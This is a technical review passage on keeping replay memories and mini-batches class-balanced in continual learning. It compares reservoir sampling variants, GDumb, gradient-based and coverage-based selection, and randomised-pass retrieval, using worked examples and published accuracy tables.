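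The learner could also keep the half-and-half batch and weight new images by 0.04 and old ones by 1.96. If all gradients were equally long, the quantity that drives the noise would be 1.92 times that of balanced sampling. This is far below the factor of ten for the digits because the old classes still fill half the batch. If gradients from the new classes were typically more than seven times as long as those from the old classes, the weighted batch would be less noisy than the balanced one.

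### Balancing later, or only from memory

A learner does not have to balance every batch. It can first learn the new classes from all their data and restore the balance afterwards. Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Incremental Learning*, introduced a well-known version of this called balanced fine-tuning. For each group of new classes, their network went through two rounds of training:

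- For 40 passes, it trained on all the new images and everything in the memory, with a learning rate that started at 0.1.
- For another 30 passes, it trained on a subset with the same number of images per class, with a learning rate that started at 0.01. To build this subset, the researchers discarded most of the new images and kept those that best represented each class's average.

Throughout training, a second loss term, called distillation, penalised the network for changing its earlier outputs for the old classes. During the balanced round, the researchers temporarily applied this penalty to the new classes too, because training on so few images of the new classes could make the network forget what it had just learned about them.

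The method was tested on CIFAR-100 with a memory of 2,000 images. Both rows below include data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped ones. Scores are averaged over all steps after the first.

| Version | 5 classes per step | 10 classes per step | 20 classes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without balanced fine-tuning | 59.2% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| With balanced fine-tuning | 63.8% | 64.0% | 63.2% |
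| Gain in points | 4.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

The accuracies are now out of date, but the comparison is still useful because both versions share the same network, memory and distillation. However, it does not separate the effect of balance from that of 30 more passes at a low learning rate. The method also did worse than iCaRL at the largest step size, when the second half of the classes arrived all at once. Each new class then had 12.5 times as many images as each old one, and the method scored 60.8%, a point below iCaRL.

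Balancing later requires identifying when a group has ended, but a camera that receives single photos indefinitely provides no such endpoint. The classifier is also still biased if it is tested between two balanced rounds. *Batch-level Experience Replay with Review for Continual Learning* (2020) postpones the correction further. It replays stored examples alongside each group, then trains the network once more on examples from the memory after the last group. This final review usually uses a lower learning rate to prevent overfitting.

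The most extreme schedule trains only on a balanced memory. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", stores examples as they arrive while keeping the classes balanced, and does no training until someone wants a prediction. It then trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples. The researchers meant the method as a challenge to the field rather than a solution.

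In single-pass tests, GDumb outperformed methods designed for that setting. On CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes, it reached 45.8% accuracy with 500 stored images, against 33.1% for ordinary replay. With 1,000 images, the scores were 61.3% and 41.3%. The other methods had access to the whole stream but apparently learned less from it than GDumb did from its stored images alone.

GDumb's results were mixed against methods that could loop over each new group of classes many times. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty groups of five classes, with 2,000 stored images, GDumb's final accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC, a method that corrects the output layer's bias. In another test, the learner started with 50 classes and received the other 50 one at a time. Averaged over the steps, GDumb scored 58.4%, iCaRL 44.2% and BiC 47.1%. Prabhu and colleagues suggest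 that methods like BiC do better with few steps and many classes per step, and get worse over longer sequences. GDumb avoids this accumulated forgetting because it trains a new network from scratch each time.

GDumb's success shows how much a small balanced set can achieve alone, and any replay method should be able to beat that result. It does not prove that balance is what matters, because the method also discards the old weights and most of the stream. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb has to retrain from scratch for every group instead of adapting to new data. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) adds that it does especially badly with few stored examples. GDumb also fits poorly with the requirement that a competitive classifier be available at any time, although training took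 only about a minute in one test.

### How much of the batch should be new?

Few experiments vary only the mix of new and old data. *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning* (Krawczyk and Gepperth, 2024) comes closest, comparing three strategies on five image datasets. The constant strategy replays one old example for every new one. The balanced strategy replays enough old examples to give every class an equal share. The weighted strategy keeps the one-to-one mix but weights the losses on old and new examples differently.

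The experiments tested the balanced strategy only with generative replay, in which a second network generates as many imitations of old examples as needed. This strategy was the most stable and had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting on almost every dataset and split, though weighting occasionally matched it. The balanced strategy's advantage was clearest when the groups differed in size.

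This ranking agrees with the variance calculation, but the balanced learners also trained more. When the last of five pairs of digits arrives, the constant strategy trains on two examples in total for each new one, and the balanced strategy trains on five. The balanced network therefore gets 2.5 times as many updates over the same number of passes. Krawczyk and Gepperth mention longer running times and higher temporary storage as drawbacks of balancing.

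For replay from a real memory, with 50 stored images per class, they compared only the constant and weighted strategies. Weighting helped, particularly in longer sequences. Basing the weights on the number of groups so far or on the number of classes usually made no clear difference. This is unsurprising when the groups are equal in size, because the two rules should then give the same weights. Class-based weights did better on a set of letters and digits with 20 classes in the first group and ten more arriving one at a time. When the first of these ten arrives, group-based weights give it half the loss, whereas class-based weights should give it 1/21.

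Their results for the constant strategy also show how far imbalance explains forgetting. The next table lists the final accuracy with a real memory for five ways of dividing ten classes into groups. The ratio is the average number of examples of each new class for every example of an old class in the last group's batches, assuming the replayed classes are balanced among themselves.

| Classes per group | Ratio in last group | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
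|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 1 | 85% | 71% | 81% | 62% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 76% | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 86% | 64% | 82% | 60% |
| 5, then 1 five times | 9 | 84% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
| 1 ten times | 9 | 15% | 37% | 56% | 38% |

(Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the classifier worked on features from a pre-trained network.)

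Accuracy falls as the ratio rises across the first, second and last rows, but the ratio at the end cannot explain the collapse in the last row. The two rows above it also end with a ratio of 9, and they do about as well as the balanced first row. Starting with a single class may be the greater problem, because the network can solve that task by giving the same answer every time. Krawczyk and Gepperth similarly suspect that the weights stay in a region that suits the first group. They also warn that results depend on the order of the classes. In the last row, the standard deviation over five runs was 40 points on SVHN and 25 on CIFAR-10.

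A much longer experiment gives some evidence against full balance. In *Disentangled Continual Learning*, Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023) generated 2,000 classes of artificial shapes, in 200 groups of ten, with about 4,000 training images of each shape. For their replay baseline, they added the new images to a balanced memory and then trained only on that memory. They expected this to work better than the usual half-and-half batch, which they thought would harm accuracy on earlier shapes, but the half-and-half batch did better in their supplementary comparison.

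The half-and-half learner did better even though, by the last group, its batches would give each new shape 199 times as many examples as each old one. This may be because it could train on all the images of each new shape. The balanced learner discarded more than 99% of them before training, because a memory of 20,000 images has room for only ten images of each of the 2,000 shapes. A fairer test would keep all the new images available to both learners and vary only how often each learner draws them. Each replay result also comes from a single run.

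Accuracy eventually fell even with the largest memory, which held 20,000 images. A later version of the experiment extended the sequence to 500 groups, and accuracy still fell. At that length, the same memory would hold only four images per shape.

### The price of equal shares

Full balance slows the learning of new classes, more so as the number of classes grows. With $C$ classes and $B$ places, a new class gets $B/C$ examples per batch. Suppose a hundred classes arrive one at a time and each must fill 500 places in batches of 64 before the next arrives. Full balance requires about 39,000 updates, whereas half-and-half batches need about 1,600. A learner with a fixed budget of updates per arriving example cannot run the extra updates, so it performs worse on new classes at first.

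Balance also makes the learner reuse its few stored examples heavily. In the example with 98 old classes, a balanced learner uses each stored image about 25 times for each pass through the new images, compared with about 0.5 times with half-and-half batches. Stored images can be reused many times even without full balance. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) calculates that, with a memory of 500 images and 32 replayed images per batch, an image stored early in a CIFAR-10 sequence is replayed about 5,000 times. With that much repetition, the network may memorise the stored images instead of learning the general features of each class.

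The useful amount of repetition depends on the data. Prabhu and colleagues varied the number of passes that GDumb made over its memory. With 2,000 images from CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 7.3% after eight passes to 27.6% after 256, and was no higher after 512. With 2,000 images of house numbers from SVHN, accuracy peaked at 89.2% after 64 passes and fell to 86.9% by 512. The network was trained only on the memory in these tests, so the figures do not apply directly to methods that replay stored images while also training on a stream.

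Altering the stored images each time the learner draws them makes the repetition less harmful. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* found that this augmentation improved accuracy, particularly when the memory was small. Mirroring and cropping add some variety, but if all twenty stored photos of foxes were taken at night, they can't show the learner what a fox looks like in daylight.

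## How can a small memory stay balanced when the stream is not?

A small memory can stay balanced if the learner counts the examples of each class and uses the counts to decide whether to store a new example and which stored example to overwrite. Reservoir sampling, the most common storage rule, ignores class in both decisions, so the memory becomes about as unbalanced as the stream. If a rare class drops out of the memory altogether, balanced mini-batches drawn from the memory cannot include it.

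### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter described in 1985, keeps a uniform random sample of a stream without knowing how long the stream will be. With a memory of $m$ slots, it works like this:

1. The learner stores the first $m$ examples.
2. When the $n$-th example arrives, the learner draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$.
3. If the number is $m$ or less, the new example overwrites whatever is in that slot. Otherwise the learner discards it.

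The $n$-th example therefore enters the memory with probability $m/n$. An earlier example was in the memory with probability $m/(n-1)$ and loses its slot with probability $1/n$, so its chance of still being there is

$$\frac{m}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{m}{n}$$

Every example so far has the same chance of being in the memory, regardless of when it arrived. This suits a stream that delivers its classes one after another, as long as they are equally common. But a class $c$ that has supplied $n_c$ of the $n$ examples fills an expected $m\,n_c/n$ of the $m$ slots, so on average the memory is as imbalanced as the stream. If a wildlife camera with 100 slots has taken 9,000 photos of foxes, 900 of deer and 100 of lynxes, it will store about 90 fox photos, 9 deer photos and 1 lynx photo. The chance that it stores no lynx photos is more than one in three.

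### How many classes go missing?

Even equally common classes can go missing if the memory is small. Suppose there are 100 such classes and 200 slots. Each slot holds some class other than class 1 with probability 0.99, so the chance that class 1 has no slot is about

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

The same holds for each of the other classes, so on average about 13 of the 100 will be missing from the memory, even though it has room for two examples of each.

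With $C$ classes and $|\mathcal{B}|$ slots, the probability that the memory leaves out one particular class is $(1-1/C)^{|\mathcal{B}|}$. *Rethinking Experience Replay* gives this expression but describes it as the probability of leaving out at least one class. With two classes and two slots, the formula gives 0.25, but the probability that either class is missing is 0.5. With 100 classes and 200 slots, it gives 0.134, but at least one class is almost certain to be missing. The expected number of missing classes is the formula's value multiplied by $C$, or 13.4 in the second example. The paper instead divides one by that value, which would give 7.5.

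Rare classes are much more likely to be left out. A class that makes up one in a thousand examples is missing from a 200-slot memory about 82% of the time.

### Two ways to count classes

Reserving $m/C$ slots for each class is a simple fix, but it requires knowing the final number of classes in advance and leaves most of the memory empty until the later classes arrive.

Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, avoid both problems with class-balancing reservoir sampling. The learner again stores everything until the memory fills up. From then on, it calls a class "full" if that class has the most stored examples or has had the most at any earlier point. It treats each new example according to its class:

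- If the class is not full, the learner always stores the example. To make room, it deletes a random example of the class that currently has the most.
- If the class is full, the new example can only replace a stored example of its own class. This happens with probability $m_c/n_c$, where $m_c$ is the number of stored examples of the class and $n_c$ is the number seen so far.

The second case is ordinary reservoir sampling within one class, so the stored foxes remain a uniform sample of all the foxes in the stream. The first case protects rare classes. Any class with fewer than $m/C$ examples in the whole stream keeps all of them, because the largest class in a full memory always has at least $m/C$ slots. The rare class is therefore never the largest, and the learner never deletes from it. (Chrysakis and Moens's definition, taken literally, also counts classes that were largest before the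 memory filled up. A rare class that opened the stream would then be full from the start and could lose examples if it returned later.)

*Rethinking Experience Replay* proposes balanced reservoir sampling, a smaller change to ordinary reservoir sampling. The learner still admits the $n$-th example with probability $m/n$, but the new example overwrites a random member of the most common class in the memory instead of a random example from the whole memory.

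Suppose the camera has six slots and photographs eight foxes, then three deer, then one lynx. The table shows the chance that it stores each photo.

| Arriving photo | Class-balancing reservoir sampling | Memory afterwards under that rule | Balanced reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes 1–6 | 1 | 6 foxes | 1 |
| Fox 7 | 0.86 | 6 foxes | 0.86 |
| Fox 8 | 0.75 | 6 foxes | 0.75 |
| Deer 1 | 1 | 5 foxes, 1 deer | 0.67 |
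| Deer 2 | 1 | 4 foxes, 2 deer | 0.60 |
| Deer 3 | 1 | 3 foxes, 3 deer | 0.55 |
| Lynx | 1 | 1 lynx, and 3 of one other species and 2 of the other | 0.50 |

Class-balancing reservoir sampling always keeps the lynx, while balanced reservoir sampling loses it half the time. Balanced reservoir sampling ends with an average of 3.7 foxes, 1.8 deer and 0.5 lynxes, close to the 4, 1.5 and 0.5 that ordinary reservoir sampling would average.

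Balanced reservoir sampling helps so little here because of the order of the stream. It protects rare examples already in the memory but does not make new ones more likely to be admitted. If the same twelve photos arrive with the lynx first and the foxes last, both balanced rules almost always end with one lynx, two deer and three foxes. The problem grows with the length of the stream. Suppose a camera with room for 200 photos has seen 10,000 photos of seven other species when its first 20 lynxes appear. Balanced reservoir sampling admits each lynx with a probability of about 0.02, so about two-thirds of the time it stores none, whereas class-balancing reservoir sampling stores all 20.

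Balanced reservoir sampling works better on the kind of stream it was designed for, where all classes are equally common. In a test with 1,020 items from six equal classes and 12 memory slots, its mean squared error from the ideal of two items per class was 0.28, against 1.64 for ordinary reservoir sampling. But adding it to a learner that already used several other improvements and a 200-slot memory raised accuracy by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on CIFAR-100.

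### Choosing a target share

Equal storage may not be the best goal. Chrysakis and Moens describe it as a prior belief that all classes are equally difficult and equally important, which is reasonable if the learner knows nothing else about them. (Networks can still forget some classes more than others when all have equal storage.)

With partitioning reservoir sampling, the designer can choose a compromise between equal shares and the stream's own shares. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, set the target share of class $i$ to

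$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples of the class so far. The table applies this to a 100-slot memory and the stream of 9,000 foxes, 900 deer and 100 lynxes.

| $\rho$ | Foxes | Deer | Lynxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the stream) | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 22 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 31 | 20 |
| 0 (equal) | 33 | 33 | 33 |

A new example of class $i$ enters the memory with probability $m_i/n_i$, where $m_i = m\,p_i$ is the class's target number of slots. If the class has had fewer examples than its target, the learner always stores the new one. To store an example when the memory is full, the learner deletes one from a class that exceeds its target, usually the class furthest over it.

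The full method is more complicated because Kim and colleagues designed it for photos that show several things at once. If a photo contains both a fox and a lynx, deleting it to reduce the number of foxes also removes a lynx. The learner therefore considers only photos whose other labels are not in short supply, and deletes the one whose removal brings the memory closest to its targets. The probability of admitting a photo with several labels depends mostly on its rarest label.

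In their experiments with balanced test sets, accuracy was best with $\rho$ near 0 and declined as $\rho$ moved towards 1 or −1. For an unbalanced test set, they used $\rho = 0.5$.

### Selecting by gradient

Another way to keep a memory varied is to compare examples by their gradients instead of their labels. In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019) required that an update on a new example not raise the loss on old ones. For a small step, this holds if the new example's gradient $g$ satisfies $g^\top g_i \ge 0$ for the gradient $g_i$ of every old example. Each old example therefore rules out some update directions. A small memory can store only some of these constraints, so the researchers aimed to keep the ones that together rule out the most directions.

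Computing this exactly is impractical. They instead chose the stored set $\mathcal{M}$ that minimises the total similarity between gradient directions:

$$\sum_{i,j\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

A greedy version that needs less computation compares each new example with ten random stored ones. Once the memory is full, it considers adding the new example only if its gradient has a negative similarity to all ten. It then picks a stored example to replace, favouring those that closely resembled other stored examples. The probability of making the swap depends on how similar the two examples are to the rest of the memory.

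This tends to balance the classes because an example's gradient depends heavily on its class. Training on a fox photo raises the fox logit and lowers the deer logit, so the gradients of two fox photos often point in similar directions. Training on a deer photo has the opposite effect on these logits. When the memory already contains many foxes, another fox is therefore unlikely to pass the test.

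Aljundi and colleagues compared both versions with reservoir sampling on five unbalanced streams of MNIST digits. In each stream, one pair of digits had 2,000 images and the other four pairs had 200 each. With 300 memory slots, reservoir sampling averaged 69.1% accuracy, the full optimisation 76.5% and the greedy version 78.0%. The greedy version's lead over reservoir sampling was largest, at 15 points, when the third pair had 2,000 images, and smallest, at 2.5 points, when the last pair did. The full optimisation did slightly worse than reservoir sampling when the last pair was the large one. These averages come from only three runs per stream.

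### Results on unbalanced streams

Chrysakis and Moens tested class-balancing reservoir sampling on much more unbalanced streams. They kept between 1% and 100% of the images of each class, so that the largest classes could have a hundred times as many as the smallest, and presented the classes one at a time. The memory had 500 slots for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for the CIFAR datasets, where the network was pre-trained. All methods with a memory drew rare stored classes more often during training, so the differences come from what was in the memory. (How much balanced drawing achieves without balanced storage is a separate question.)

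| Storage rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Reservoir sampling | 67.9% | 64.1% | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| Greedy gradient selection | 74.2% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 23.0% |
| Class-balancing reservoir sampling | 83.3% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 40.2% |

Class-balancing reservoir sampling, which only counts labels, beat ordinary reservoir sampling by 11 to 19 points. Gradient selection also beat ordinary reservoir sampling on three of the datasets, but by less, and it did worse on CIFAR-100. It took at least ten times as long per batch, and its gradients needed 8 to 36 times as much space as the stored images. Class-balancing reservoir sampling took about as long as ordinary reservoir sampling and needed almost no extra space.

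The advantage of balanced storage shrinks as the memory grows. On Fashion-MNIST it was 12.8 points with 100 slots and 1.9 with 5,000. Class-balancing reservoir sampling with 100 slots (66.5%) did better than ordinary reservoir sampling with 500 (64.3%).

A large memory can't stay perfectly balanced if some classes have too few examples to fill their share. In one of Chrysakis and Moens's illustrations, the smallest of five classes had 51 images. A memory of 255 slots could hold 51 images of every class, but in a memory of 1,000 slots, the spare slots must go to the larger classes or stay empty.

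Kim and colleagues found similar gains on long-tailed streams of single-label images. On MNIST, partitioning reservoir sampling scored 68.5%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary reservoir sampling and 62.5% for greedy gradient selection. On the SVHN house numbers, the three methods scored 69.9%, 55.1% and 66.5%, respectively. A network that trained once on all the shuffled SVHN images reached 70.7%, only 0.8 points more than the network with the balanced memory.

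They also divided everyday photographs with 70 kinds of object into four groups and measured forgetting separately for common and rare classes. With reservoir sampling, classes with fewer than 200 training images lost about 56% of their best earlier score by the end, while those with more than 900 lost 15%. With partitioning reservoir sampling, the losses were 26% and 22%. The model forgot somewhat more about the common classes than with reservoir sampling, as expected when some of their memory slots go to rare classes.

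All these results are from 2019 and 2020, and the networks were small or pre-trained, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what is possible now. But more recent work still finds an advantage in counting classes.

### Which examples of a class should the learner keep?

The rules above that count classes determine how many examples of each class to store, but they select those examples at random or nearly so. *D-CBRS* (2022) objects that this treats every example of a class as equally informative. If nine in ten fox photos were taken at night, a random selection of ten will contain one daytime photo on average, and none about a third of the time.

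Herding, the selection method in iCaRL, picks examples whose average features match those of the whole class. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the class, the $k$-th choice is

$$x_k = \arg\min_x \left\lVert \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big(\phi(x) + \sum_{j<k}\phi(x_j)\Big)\right\rVert$$

Suppose four photos have a single feature each, with values 0, 2, 3 and 7. Their average is 3, so herding first picks 3 and then 2, which brings the average of the selection to 2.5. It picks 7 third because that gives an average of 4, which is closer to 3 than the 1.67 that 0 would give. When new classes arrive and fewer slots are left for each old class, the learner can delete the last picks first, and the remaining photos still approximate the average.

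Herding selects images whose average matches the class average, which suits iCaRL because it classifies images by comparing them with class averages. But herding needs all the images of a class at once and an extra pass through them, so it doesn't fit a stream that delivers each example once. The selected images can also match the average without covering all the kinds of photo in the class.

The opposite approach is to store examples that are hard to predict from those already in memory. This risks filling the memory with blurred or mislabelled photos, which are hard to predict because they are flawed. Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, therefore scored each new example on surprise and learnability. Surprise is high if a simple model fitted to the memory gives the example's label a low probability. Learnability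 is high if the same model can predict the label once it has also trained on that example. A mislabelled photo is surprising but hard to learn, because it contradicts the stored photos that resemble it. When the researchers left out learnability, the memory collected many such outliers.

They also found that storing new examples too early can lower accuracy. While lynxes are arriving, the learner trains on them anyway, so a stored lynx adds little yet, but the fox it replaced is no longer available for replay. In a test on CIFAR-10, replacing stored examples early in each group led to lower final accuracy than replacing them later. They fixed this by applying reservoir sampling to the examples with high scores, which spreads the replacements over time. Class-balancing reservoir sampling should have the same weakness, since it stores every example of a new class until that class is among the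 largest. But storing examples immediately also keeps it from missing a rare class, because a learner that waits for more lynxes may not see any.

### What CARES found

*CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) selects examples using a separate, pretrained network that stays fixed. New examples collect in a temporary pool between memory updates. At each update, the learner combines the pool with the old memory, divides the slots about equally among the classes, and chooses examples within each class that together cover its features well.

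To measure coverage, let $z_i$ be the frozen network's features for candidate $i$, scaled to length 1. The learner looks for a set $S$ that makes this sum large:

$$F(S)=\sum_i \max_{j\in S}\; s_j \,\max(0,\, z_i^\top z_j)$$

Each candidate contributes its similarity to the stored example that represents it best, so a second photo of the same scene adds almost nothing. The weight $s_j$ depends on density, or how close the example's neighbours are. It is low for isolated examples, which may be outliers, and for those in very crowded regions. The learner builds the set one example at a time, adding the one that raises $F$ most.

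Shanbhag and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100, split into 20 groups of five classes, with a memory of 100 images. By the end, a memory divided equally among the classes held one image of each.

| Selection | Slots per class | Balanced stream | Unbalanced stream | Some labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not controlled | 59.0% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Random | Equal | 59.5% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
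| Coverage | Not controlled | 59.8% | 46.3% | 61.4% |
| Coverage | Equal | 60.0% | 55.1% | 61.4% |
| Coverage and density | Not controlled | 59.8% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Coverage and density (CARES) | Equal | 61.5% | 54.9% | 62.1% |

On the unbalanced stream, dividing the slots equally among the classes raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points, however the learner chose examples. With equal slots, choosing examples for coverage instead of at random added only about 2 points, and the density weights added nothing. Choosing for coverage gained little over random storage when the slots were not divided equally, because classes with more candidates took up more of the memory. The iCaRL baseline, which uses herding, scored 60.7% on the balanced stream but 44.3% on the unbalanced one, no better than random storage.

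These results are task-incremental, so the network had only five classes to choose from at test time. In a separate test with 200 memory slots, the same method scored 63.6% when the network was given the group and 9.8% when it had to choose among all hundred classes. So the evidence that equal storage helps with unbalanced streams in the class-incremental setting comes mainly from the older experiments, where the gains were at least as large.

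In class-incremental tests on CIFAR-100 without deliberate imbalance, CARES reached 14.3% accuracy with 200 memory slots and 25.2% with 2,000, compared with 11.7% and 20.8% for ordinary replay. A method that selects examples by matching gradients did slightly better with the smaller memory (14.9%) and worse with the larger one (22.5%). On another dataset, CARES ran more than twice as fast as that method because it doesn't compute gradients to choose examples.

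CARES needs storage beyond the memory itself. In the unbalanced CIFAR-100 test, its temporary pool held up to 200 images, twice as many as the memory. It also depends on a frozen network whose features suit the new images. Three pre-trained networks gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, but such networks usually train on everyday photographs like those in CIFAR-100, and their features might be much less useful for medical scans or sonar recordings.

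## How should classes be drawn from memory into each batch?

When the memory holds many more classes than a batch can replay, the best-supported method is to draw classes in shuffled passes, so that every stored class appears once before any appears again. Drawing classes independently at random gives them the same average share of the batches but leaves some out for hundreds of updates. In *Beyond Class Marginals*, Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) found that shuffled passes raised final accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 percentage points over independent draws in their main experiments. In several other settings, particularly with larger batches, shuffled passes made no clear difference.

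### Four retrieval rules

Suppose the wildlife camera's memory holds photos of six species, and each update replays two of these photos alongside the new ones. The learner could choose them in any of these ways:

- Uniform retrieval draws photos at random without looking at the species. If half of the stored photos show foxes, so will about half of the replayed ones.
- Independent class-balanced retrieval draws two different species at random for every batch, then a random photo of each.
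- Fixed cycling goes through the species in a set order. Hickok and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Watch Your Step*, give the example of a learner that replays four classes at a time. If the last class was number 10, the next batch contains classes 11 to 14, and the one after that 15 to 18.
- Randomised-pass replay, the method of Dai and colleagues, shuffles the species, deals them out two at a time until none are left, and shuffles again.

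The table shows six updates under each of the three class-balanced rules.

| Update | Independent draws | Fixed cycling | Randomised passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox, boar | fox, deer | hare, fox |
| 2 | boar, lynx | boar, badger | deer, lynx |
| 3 | deer, lynx | lynx, hare | badger, boar |
| 4 | badger, boar | fox, deer | lynx, badger |
| 5 | deer, hare | boar, badger | boar, hare |
| 6 | deer, lynx | lynx, hare | fox, deer |

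Dai and colleagues describe such schedules by three properties. The class share is how often a class appears, and under all three rules each species appears in a third of the batches in the long run. The rehearsal gap is the number of updates between successive appearances of a class. For foxes, this gap is 3 under fixed cycling and 5 in this example of randomised passes, while under independent draws foxes have not reappeared by the sixth update. Class co-occurrence is which classes appear together. Fixed cycling always pairs foxes with deer, whereas the other two rules keep changing the pairs.

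Randomised passes balance the classes over a whole pass, but not at every update. Once a fox has appeared, no fox can appear again until the next pass. The earlier result was that each balanced update follows the average per-class loss in expectation. With randomised passes, this therefore holds only in the long run, not for each update given the ones before it.

### How long can a class wait?

Let $C$ be the number of classes in the memory and $b$ the number of examples replayed per update, with $b \le C$. Independent class-balanced retrieval includes a given class in each batch with probability $p = b/C$, regardless of what came before. For the gap to be exactly $g$ updates, the class has to miss $g-1$ batches and then appear, so

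$$\Pr[G = g] = (1-p)^{g-1}\,p$$

This is a geometric distribution. Its mean is $1/p = C/b$, and the chance of a gap longer than $g$ is

$$\Pr[G > g] = (1-p)^{g}$$

With 200 classes and 8 replayed examples, $p$ is 0.04 and the mean gap is 25 updates. About 13% of gaps are longer than 50 updates and 1.7% are longer than 100. Gaps have no upper limit, and a long run contains enough of them that some will be extreme. In 3,000 updates, the classes make 24,000 appearances in total, so about seven gaps should exceed 200 updates. Each doubling of the run adds about 17 updates to the expected longest gap.

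Randomised passes do have an upper limit. With the same numbers, a pass takes 25 batches. The longest wait occurs when a class appears in the first batch of one pass and the last batch of the next. It then waits through the other 24 batches of the first pass and all 25 of the second, which makes a gap of 49. In general,

$$G \le 2\left\lceil \frac{C}{b} \right\rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $b$ does not divide $C$, some batches contain the end of one pass and the start of the next. To avoid drawing a class twice in such a batch, the learner moves any class already in it to the end of the new pass. This doesn't break the limit, because those classes have only just appeared and come back within $\lceil C/b \rceil$ updates.

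Dai and colleagues simulated the rules for 3,000 updates on a memory with equal numbers of examples from 200 classes, replaying 8 at a time.

| Rule | Mean gap | Median | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform retrieval | 25.2 | 18 | 115 | 307 |
| Independent class-balanced draws | 24.8 | 17 | 112 | 263 |
| Randomised passes | 25.0 | 25 | 46 | 49 |

With 200 classes and 8 per batch, fixed cycling would make every gap exactly 25 batches. No schedule can make the longest gap shorter, because 24 batches have room for only 192 classes. But keeping every gap at 25 means repeating the same 25 groups of classes, so each class always appears with the same seven others. With randomised passes, two given classes share a batch about once every 28 passes.

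In a real stream, the memory gains and loses classes during a pass. The learner inserts each new class at a random position among those still to come and removes any class that has left the memory. Suppose the memory holds at most $C_{\max}$ classes while a class waits, and $I$ new classes enter the pass in that time. The class may have to wait for up to $C_{\max}-1$ others in the current pass, and its own turn comes within the next $C_{\max}$ places. Each newcomer can delay it by one more place, so

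$$G \le \left\lceil \frac{2C_{\max} - 1 + I}{b} \right\rceil$$

This applies only while the class stays in memory. Dai and colleagues checked the limit during training on a long-tailed stream from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. With randomised passes, no gap exceeded the limit, and the longest gap in a run averaged 48 updates. With independent draws, gaps exceeded the limit about a thousand times per run, and the longest averaged 176 updates.

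### The main experiments

To test whether shorter gaps improve the classifier, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet from random weights in a single pass over CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, each divided into ten groups of classes. Each update used 32 new images and 8 from a memory of 5,120. They trained it with ER-ACE, a replay method whose loss on new images leaves out any old class missing from the incoming batch.

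The experiments combined each of the four retrieval rules with two storage rules: ordinary reservoir sampling and balanced reservoir sampling, which overwrites examples of the most common class in memory. In the long-tailed streams, the largest class in each group had 10 or 100 times as many images as the smallest. The table gives the final accuracies, averaged over ten runs.

| Stream | Storage | Uniform | Independent balanced | Fixed cycling | Randomised passes |
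|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, balanced | Reservoir | 18.8% | 19.4% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| | Balanced | 18.9% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 to 1 | Reservoir | 9.4% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| | Balanced | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | Reservoir | 6.7% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| | Balanced | 7.6% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 to 1 | Reservoir | 7.1% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
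| | Balanced | 8.1% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

With uniform draws from memory, balanced storage added 0.9 to 1.9 points on the long-tailed streams and had no clear effect on the balanced one. With reservoir storage, switching from uniform to independent class-balanced draws added 0.7 to 1.8 points on the long-tailed streams and 0.7 on the balanced one.

On the 10-to-1 CIFAR-100 stream, balancing both the storage and the draws gave 11.4%, only slightly more than the little over 11% from balancing either one alone. Balanced draws could replace balanced storage here because the memory was large enough to keep some images of every class. In Chrysakis and Moens's experiments, which used smaller memories and more uneven streams, adding balanced storage to balanced draws still helped a great deal.

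Replacing independent draws with randomised passes raised average accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 points with reservoir storage and by 0.58 to 1.77 points with balanced storage. All eight differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Randomised passes also had higher average accuracy than fixed cycling in all eight comparisons, but the difference on the 100-to-1 stream could be due to chance. On the long-tailed streams where Dai and colleagues compared common and rare classes, the rare classes gained at least as much as the common ones.

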